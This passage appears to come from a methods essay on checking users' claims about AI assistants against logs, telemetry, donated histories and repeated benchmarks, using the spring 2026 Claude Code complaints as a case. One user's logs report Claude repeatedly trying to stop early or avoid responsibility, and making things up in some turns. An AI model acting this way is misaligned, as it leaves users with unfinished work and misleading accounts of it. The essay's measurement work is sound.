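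A separate analysis by METR (2026) tried to measure time savings from logs alone, using 5,305 records of seven METR staff members working with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of work, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to 13 times for another.

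Several of these staff estimated their own savings, and every estimate was lower than the log figure. This doesn't show that they underestimated their gains, because a figure from a log isn't necessarily accurate. METR regards these log figures as upper bounds. The language model's time estimates had been compared with only 34 human ones, and most of the model's were longer. The model also tended to count work as successful when the user moved on or left without complaining, but an invisible failure looks the same in a log. The staff's lower estimates may be closer to the truth, or they may also be too high, since METR itself has found that people exaggerate.

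### Comparing telemetry with surveys

Some studies compare one group's reports with another group's records. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two years of telemetry, which are records that software collects automatically as people use it, from 800 users of JetBrains code editors. Half of them used the company's AI assistant. The researchers also asked 62 other professionals how AI had changed their work. The last two columns of the table give the average change per month from October 2022 to September 2024.

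| Aspect of work | Said it increased | Said it decreased | What the telemetry counted | AI users | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82.3% | 3.2% | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Code quality | 48.4% | 9.7% | Times debugging began | No clear trend | −0.46 |
| Editing own code | 43.5% | 6.5% | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Using outside code | 37.1% | 19.4% | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
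| Switching between tasks | 25.8% | 21.0% | Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that people notice little change outside productivity, but the telemetry shows several changes. The reports and the telemetry differ most on task switching. Most respondents (53.2%) reported no change, but switching rose in one group of editor users and fell in the other. The two sources differ less on editing, where respondents who said they edited more far outnumbered those who said they edited less, which is consistent with the rise in deletions.

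Because the two groups contain different people, the study can't show that anyone's belief was wrong. The 62 respondents may have described their own work accurately. The telemetry also doesn't quite measure what the survey asked about. Someone can type more characters without getting more done, and people who type more will also delete more. Starting the debugger more often could mean worse code or more careful checking. The researchers acknowledge that these measures are rough proxies and that the trends may have other causes.

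The comparison group may also have used AI, because people counted as non-users as long as they hadn't used JetBrains's own assistant. ChatGPT was the tool survey respondents used most (42 of the 62), and the telemetry wouldn't identify someone who used it in a browser. Neither the survey nor the telemetry measured accuracy directly. The closest survey question was about code quality, which depends on the developer as well as the AI.

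### Comparing donated histories with their owners' beliefs

A stronger design asks the same people for both their beliefs and their logs. For *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 52 people donated an analysis of their histories with ChatGPT or Claude, covering about 141,000 messages in all. The study concerned personal questions without a correct answer, such as whether to leave a job. The researchers distinguished eight roles that users give an AI. In four, users want to be told what to think, do or write, and in the other four they want help working it out.

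Participants first ranked the roles by how often they thought they had used each one. They then uploaded their interaction histories, and a language model classified each message. Twelve of the 52 participants had correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing. Participants also tended to overlook the times they had asked the AI to decide. When a role that involved asking the AI to decide was among a participant's three most common, the participant had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for roles in which the AI only helped.

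The study followed several of the steps above. It recorded each participant's belief first, then compared it with that person's log. It also repeated the analysis using only the last six months, the period participants had been told to consider, and got the same result. But the beliefs were about how participants used the AI, not how often it was right. A user could misremember what she asked for and still be good at judging whether the answers were accurate.

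Some of the mismatch may also arise because the classifier and the user define roles differently. The classifier treated "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" as asking the AI to decide, but the person who wrote it may have wanted ideas. In a test sample, the classifier agreed with one human annotator on 72% of messages and with another on 74%, and the annotators agreed with each other about as often. If two roles were nearly tied in someone's history, errors of this size could easily change which came first.

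After seeing the results, 92% of participants agreed that the report described their use accurately, and about two thirds expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Participants' agreement is weak evidence that the labels were right. They had accepted a report that differed considerably from their own earlier rankings, so they might also have accepted a somewhat inaccurate one.

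### What a survey alone leaves unchecked

METR's survey of technical workers had no logs to check the answers against. Respondents' answers to different questions were moderately consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public examples of only two people's work, and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. They may have corrected a real error or overcorrected, and the survey can't show which.

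*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* comes closer to testing beliefs about accuracy. Its three-wave survey asked students and academic staff about their use of ChatGPT and included four mathematics problems that the researchers could mark. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the simplest problem to 47.8% on the most complex. On the most complex problem, people's belief that their solution was correct exceeded their actual accuracy by 34.6 points.

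That gap is less certain than it looks, because the figures for belief and accuracy may come from different people. The survey asked only ChatGPT users whether their solution was correct, but the accuracy figures seem to include everyone's answers. Those figures match 20, 17 and 14 out of 21 for the three easier problems and 11 out of 23 for the hardest, which suggests that not everyone answered all four. With only 23 answers to the hardest problem, the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from 29% to 67%.

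Even if the gap is real, the survey can't show whether ChatGPT or the participant made the mistake. A participant with a wrong answer may have copied a wrong solution from ChatGPT, left out a constraint when typing in the problem, or changed a correct solution afterwards. The survey also relied on participants to report whether they had consulted ChatGPT. By the third wave, 95.7% said they used AI every day. With logs, researchers could have checked that figure and seen what ChatGPT answered.

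### Who donates and what they reveal

People who let researchers see their logs differ from other users. Of 932 people who began the survey by Cheng and colleagues, 139 qualified by using ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal questions and having more than 50 conversations. Only 52 of those completed the study. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Such rules ensure there is enough data to analyse, but they exclude anyone who noticed a few bad mistakes and stopped using the assistant. If those people judged its accuracy differently from the ones who stayed, a study of people who share their logs will misrepresent users in general.

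Donors wrote most of the messages in their chat histories before anyone asked for them, so the study is less likely to have changed their behaviour than in a public collection such as WildChat, whose users knew that researchers would publish what they wrote. Donated conversations were also longer, averaging 6.0 pairs of messages in the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, compared with 2.6 among WildChat's heaviest users. Donated histories are therefore better evidence about long sessions, provided that donors don't delete the awkward parts first.

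Protecting donors' privacy can make their answers harder to check. Karnam and colleagues paid participants $5 for their conversations, obtained through the right of access in European data protection law, which lets people request the data a company holds about them. The researchers left out the file of profile details, but the conversations could still identify someone, so they keep the data on secure servers and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. Until then, they can reread an answer if they doubt a label.

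Cheng and colleagues' tool sent each conversation history to Google's Gemini model for labelling, without saving the text. It gave the participant a file of labels, dates and totals to inspect before deciding whether to share it. Not saving the text protects participants better, but it means nobody can later check whether a particular answer was correct. A study of accuracy would need labellers who could see the answers. For the hospital analyst, they would also need patients' records, so they would probably have to be hospital staff.

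Companies that run assistants don't have to recruit users to donate their logs. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, for example, covered about 235,000 people. But a company would still have to ask users for their overall judgements, and outside researchers who disagree with the company's labels can't rescore the sessions.

### Work outside the log

A user's report usually covers more activity than a single log records. METR's analysis of its staff's Claude Code use left out work they did with other agents and in ordinary chat windows. It also measured their time by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. This method would miss most of a half hour spent reading the agent's code, so the agent would seem to have saved more time than it did.

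A log that omits some of a user's questions can also distort the accuracy comparison. Suppose an analyst says her assistant is right 90% of the time, but it is right on only 75% of the questions in her work log. Her estimate may also cover questions she asks on her phone, which make up 30% of her use and are mostly simple. If the assistant is right on 95% of those, its overall accuracy is 81%, and her estimate is too high by 9 points rather than 15. The researcher should either obtain both logs or ask her about the work account alone.

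A log can also make the assistant look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out errors that the analyst fixed by hand without saying so. Labellers need the files she was working on, and preferably the version she finally used, to catch these errors.

### Answers that are hard to score

Some of the 60 sampled answers may have no single correct version. Suppose 12 of them suggested wording for the analyst's report, and the labellers passed all 12 because nothing in them was false. The assistant got 45 of 60 right (75%) with these answers included, and 33 of 48 (69%) without them. The right figure to compare with the analyst's claim depends on whether she had such answers in mind when she made it, so the researcher should ask her beforehand and report both figures.

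If nobody can agree whether the 12 suggestions were good enough, the researcher can still set limits on the accuracy rate. Counting them all as wrong gives 33 out of 60, or 55%, and counting them all as right gives 45 out of 60, or 75%. The analyst's claim of 90% is well above both. A claim of 70% would fall between them, and the researcher could not confirm or reject it without an agreed standard for scoring the 12 suggestions.

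Human labellers are expensive, so most large studies use language models to label the logs. This is riskier when labelling accuracy than when labelling topics or roles, because the model may share the assistant's errors. Suppose the assistant is right 75% of the time, and the labelling model marks 95% of the right answers as correct but, because of shared errors, also marks 70% of the wrong ones as correct. It would then mark about 89% of all answers as correct. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the analyst's estimate of 90% was almost exactly right, and a larger sample would make that conclusion look more certain.

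Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested three models from different companies and found that the models agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with people. But all three could still accept the same popular misconception or miss the same leading zero in a patient's identifier.

Privacy concerns can lead researchers to choose the wrong labeller. Karnam and colleagues classified ChatGPT conversations with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, which already held the conversations. This is sensible for labelling topics, but in a study of accuracy, one OpenAI model would be judging another's answers.

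The researcher can find out how much this matters by having people check some of the model's labels from scratch. They should check a random sample of the answers it passed as well as those it failed, because any errors it shares with the assistant will be among the passes. They also need evidence that neither model produced. To check the ward 6 average, they would recalculate it from the admission records.

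## Whether users are right when they say an assistant has got worse

If the hospital analyst says in April that her assistant has got worse since February, she is comparing her overall judgement now with one she remembers. The assistant may have changed, but she may also be giving it harder work or expecting more from it. Usually nobody outside the company can tell which. When a company later admits to a fault, though, we can compare users' complaints with what went wrong and when.

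### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many developers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group. On April 2 she posted on GitHub an analysis of 6,852 session files. According to VentureBeat, she concluded that nobody could trust Claude Code with complex engineering any more.

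benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted a version with the same figures and explained that Claude had written it from benvanik's own logs. Between January 30 and February 12, Claude read files 6.6 times for every edit it made. Between March 8 and March 23, it did so only 2.0 times. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. The analysis blamed a cut in how much Claude reasoned before answering, and linked the decline to an update that hid its reasoning trace from users.

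Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, disputed that conclusion. Posting as bcherny, he wrote that the update changed only what users saw, but he named two other changes that had affected reasoning. Since February 9, a new model, Opus 4.6, had set its own thinking time for each request (adaptive thinking), and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. He said that Anthropic had told users about the lower setting in a message in the program and that they could change it back. He called the charge that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code false.

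The complaints continued. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes a research manager at Microsoft who had set the effort to maximum and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy". On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Began | Ended | Effect |
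|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 | April 7 | Less reasoning before answers |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in any session left idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final answer | April 16 | April 20 | Worse code |

### What the users got right

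Users were right that the quality of Claude Code had fallen. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026), an independent developer's comment on Anthropic's postmortem, calls the complaints "grounded in real problems". The faults were in the software around the model, and Anthropic found no effect on customers who used the model through its API.

How far quality fell is less clear. Anthropic gave only one figure, a 3% drop on one evaluation, which it attributed to the word limit. It gave no figure for deleting reasoning, which may have done far more harm to the people affected. Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but Willison had 11 open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Two developers who used Claude Code differently could therefore have given opposite accounts of it in the same week and both been right.

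Some of the most widely shared evidence of a large decline was weak. One viral post claimed that Claude had become 67% "dumber". That figure matches the analysis's estimate of how much shorter Claude's reasoning had become by late February, which is not a measure of how often it was right. Another post reported that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on a test called BridgeBench. But VentureBeat reports that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one had 30. On the six shared tasks, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, according to an outside researcher. (These figures don't quite fit together either, since the earlier run's headline score was 83.3%.)

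Users' dates for the decline fit Anthropic's account less well. In benvanik's logs, the number of reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, and was 2.5 in the week of March 2. Most of the drop came before any of the changes Anthropic listed. Adaptive thinking began at about the time of the drop, and Cherny agreed that it would have affected how much Claude reasoned, so the postmortem may have left out a cause.

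The logs may also reflect a change in the work. The engineer ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. The published percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the good period, compared with about 15,000 in the bad one. The good period also began before Opus 4.6 came out, so its data may come partly from an older model. *Claude Code EAP Report* (Christie, 2026) compared the two models on one user's 2,837 tasks and found that Opus 4.6 took 44% more actions per task than Opus 4.5, but a model can work differently without being right more or less often.

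The analysis also counted how often a script caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility. The script fired 173 times after March 8 and never before then. But the engineer apparently wrote it in response to the problem, so it couldn't have caught earlier cases.

The analysis was partly right about the cause, since the lower effort setting reduced Claude's reasoning and the bug discarded reasoning. But it attributed the decline to the update that hid reasoning, which reached users between March 5 and March 12, immediately after the effort setting changed. The timing can't show which change was responsible, because any decline that followed one would also have followed the other.

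The analysis also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when demand was high. It tested whether quality was worst during American working hours and found the reverse after March 8, when estimated reasoning was 18% shorter outside those hours. It then pointed to low values at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. as signs of heavy load. Patterns like this are easy to find in any large set of outcomes. One way to guard against this is to correct for the number of tests, as Christie's report did. Of its 529 main statistical tests, 21 remained significant after the correction. Without it, we would expect about 26 to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

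Anthropic's first explanation was incomplete too. Cherny's first reply didn't mention the bug that deleted reasoning, which was active at the time. He later read five transcripts from one dissatisfied user and found that the effort setting had been high throughout. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, and he suggested turning adaptive thinking off. The user did, and reported similarly poor results. Even with the company's records, it was hard to establish the cause of a bad answer.

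### The case against Anthropic's account

Anthropic sells Claude Code and wrote the fullest account of its faults, so it had reasons to make them look accidental, limited and over. A critic writing as arknill accepts that the three faults were real but calls Anthropic's account half the truth. He points out that all three changes would have cut Anthropic's costs and that two of them never appeared in the public list of updates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, describes a widespread suspicion that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its systems but has denied that it deliberately degrades its models.

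The argument from cost is weaker than it looks, because changes that save computing are the ones most likely to reduce quality. We would expect to find them behind complaints whether or not the company meant to trade quality for savings. The bug may even have raised costs, because Anthropic says it stopped the system from reusing stored text and probably made users reach their limits sooner. Arknill admits he can't prove intent. His point about the missing updates is stronger, because users can't check whether a product has changed if the company doesn't record the change.

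Arknill also questions when the faults ended. Arknill reads the update list as saying that the April 7 change restored high effort only for business customers and people using the programming interface, and that individual subscribers didn't get it back until April 21. VentureBeat describes the April 7 entry the same way. A subscriber who complained on April 15 could therefore have been right, although Anthropic's dates suggest that nothing was wrong that day.

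The postmortem also did not cover complaints that Opus 4.7, released on April 16, was worse than Opus 4.6. Arknill cites Anthropic's results on a test of finding information in very long texts, where the score fell from 91.9% to 59.2% at one text length. A newer model can be better overall and still be worse for someone who works with long documents. Nolan also cites a security company's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. That difference is too small to support claims of a collapse, and the comparison is between two models rather than one product before and after March.

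### The bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic had been through a similar episode the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but their reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

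On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Two more faults appeared in the last week of August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word.

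Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time on the correct servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, average accuracy falls by only 0.16 points, which no one could detect from complaints. At 16% of requests, it falls by 3.2 points. But the routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. That user would lose the full 20 points and could expect 24 right answers out of 40 instead of 32. She would have good reason to complain, even though most users noticed nothing.

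Even when an assistant has a real fault, some complaints about it can be mistaken. People complain about assistants all the time, and the bug affected so few requests in early August that many of the people complaining then had probably never encountered it. By early September, a complaint was much more likely to reflect a real fault, because about 30% of Claude Code users had had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

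Anthropic's tests missed the faults in both years. In 2025, this was partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. In 2026, as InfoQ explains, many staff used different versions of Claude Code from the public, and the tests were too narrow to catch a 3% drop. A company's statement that it can't reproduce a problem is therefore only modest evidence that users are wrong.

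### When the judge changes instead

People can also become less satisfied with a product that hasn't changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a request and sees answers from two models. The visitor votes for one answer, calls them tied or says both are bad, and only then learns the models' names.

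The researchers kept only votes on pairs of models that stayed the same, either because the company had published a dated version or because anyone could download the finished model. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

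The models were fixed, so an update can't be the cause. Voting was also blind, which means rumours that a model had got worse couldn't lead voters to mark it down. The remaining possible causes are the voters, their requests and the website. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of requests, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. It was 1.30 points a month on easy English requests. The rise also continued between changes to the website's design.

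The rise came from existing voters as well as new ones. Among voters active for at least a month, the same voter's "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30, though this figure is based on only 11,642 votes. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. The study identifies voters by network address, so some may be several people in one office.

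Voters' preferences between models changed much less. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, when there were fewer votes. Chen and colleagues explain the 2024 pattern by a rising threshold for what voters accept. Suppose two answers deserve 60 and 70 out of 100. Someone who accepts anything above 65 will vote for the better answer. If her threshold rises to 75, she will say both are bad, though she still prefers the same one.

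Like dissatisfaction in a conversation log, a "both are bad" vote doesn't show that the answers were inaccurate, and the study had no text to check. Voters may also have got better at spotting mistakes. If the analyst starts testing formulas she used to accept, she will reject more of them, and her new judgments will be more accurate than her old ones. The votes don't show whether people raised their standards or checked the answers more closely.

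The paper's title also claims more than its data can show. The researchers chose models that couldn't change, so they could not have found an assistant getting worse. They acknowledge that companies sometimes change a model under the same name, and cite research that found differences between two 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT. Their voters never said that a model had declined, so we have to infer that someone who judges the same answers more harshly would be more likely to think a model had declined.

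Rising standards could explain the steady background of complaints that made Anthropic's early reports hard to interpret. They are a poor explanation for a sudden wave of complaints about one product, because the change on Chatbot Arena was slow and affected nearly every model the researchers tested. They also don't worsen public opinion of every company. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, found that the share of negative Reddit posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. The share for Anthropic's models fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, perhaps because its products improved faster than people's expectations.

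### How to test a new complaint

Testing whether an assistant has got worse requires giving it the same tasks before and after the suspected change. The tasks should have answers that can be scored without knowing which version produced them. Comparing older and newer answers in a user's logs isn't enough, because her requests may have become harder.

Even an unchanged model will give some different answers the second time. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, point out that this can happen even with the model's deliberate randomness switched off, because small rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests it is processing. They therefore use a version of McNemar's test, which a statistician devised in 1947 for comparing two results from the same cases. It ignores every task with the same result both times and looks only at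 those that flipped. If b tasks went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, then:

p-value = chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin

Suppose an assistant got 400 of 500 tasks right in February and 388 of the same 500 right in April. Forty results changed, 26 from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of 26 or more going from right to wrong would be 4%, so this is fairly good evidence of a decline. A researcher who compared 80% with 77.6% as though they came from different tasks would get a chance of about 18%, and might dismiss a real decline as noise.

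With enough tasks, Kübler and colleagues could detect drops as small as 0.3%. If the results flip on a tenth of tasks, their formula implies that a researcher needs about 690 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop. With 50 tasks, she could reliably detect only drops of about 11 points or more. Coding agents may vary more from run to run, which would require more tasks. Running each task several times also helps, because it separates tasks the assistant can no longer do from tasks it failed once.

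The choice of tasks can also make an unchanged assistant seem worse. Suppose the analyst saves 50 requests that the assistant got right in February, each of which it would get right 90% of the time. When she repeats them in April, she should expect about five failures even if the assistant hasn't changed. No task can flip from wrong to right, because she saved only successes, and five flips in the same direction give a p-value of 3%. She should choose the tasks before seeing how the assistant does on them.

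MarginLab, an independent group, already runs such a test. Prompted by the 2025 bugs, it gives the latest version of Claude Code a fixed set of programming tasks every day, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. In early 2026, qwesr123 reported in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. But a daily test needs a stricter significance threshold than a single test. At the usual 5%, 30 independent tests of an unchanged product have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

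The tasks also have to resemble the work that people complain about. A test that starts a new session for every task would have missed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, because the bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. To test the analyst's complaint, some tasks should continue a long conversation, and some should resume it after a break of an hour or more. If the scores fall, the tester can look for the cause by changing one setting at a time. Anthropic did this with Claude Code's instructions, removing lines and measuring the effect of each, and found that its word limit had done harm.

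The analyst can test her own standards too. If she rated 60 answers in February and saved them, she can rate them again in April, mixed with new answers to the same requests and with the dates hidden. If the new answers are right as often as the old ones but she now gives the old ones lower ratings, her judgement has changed.
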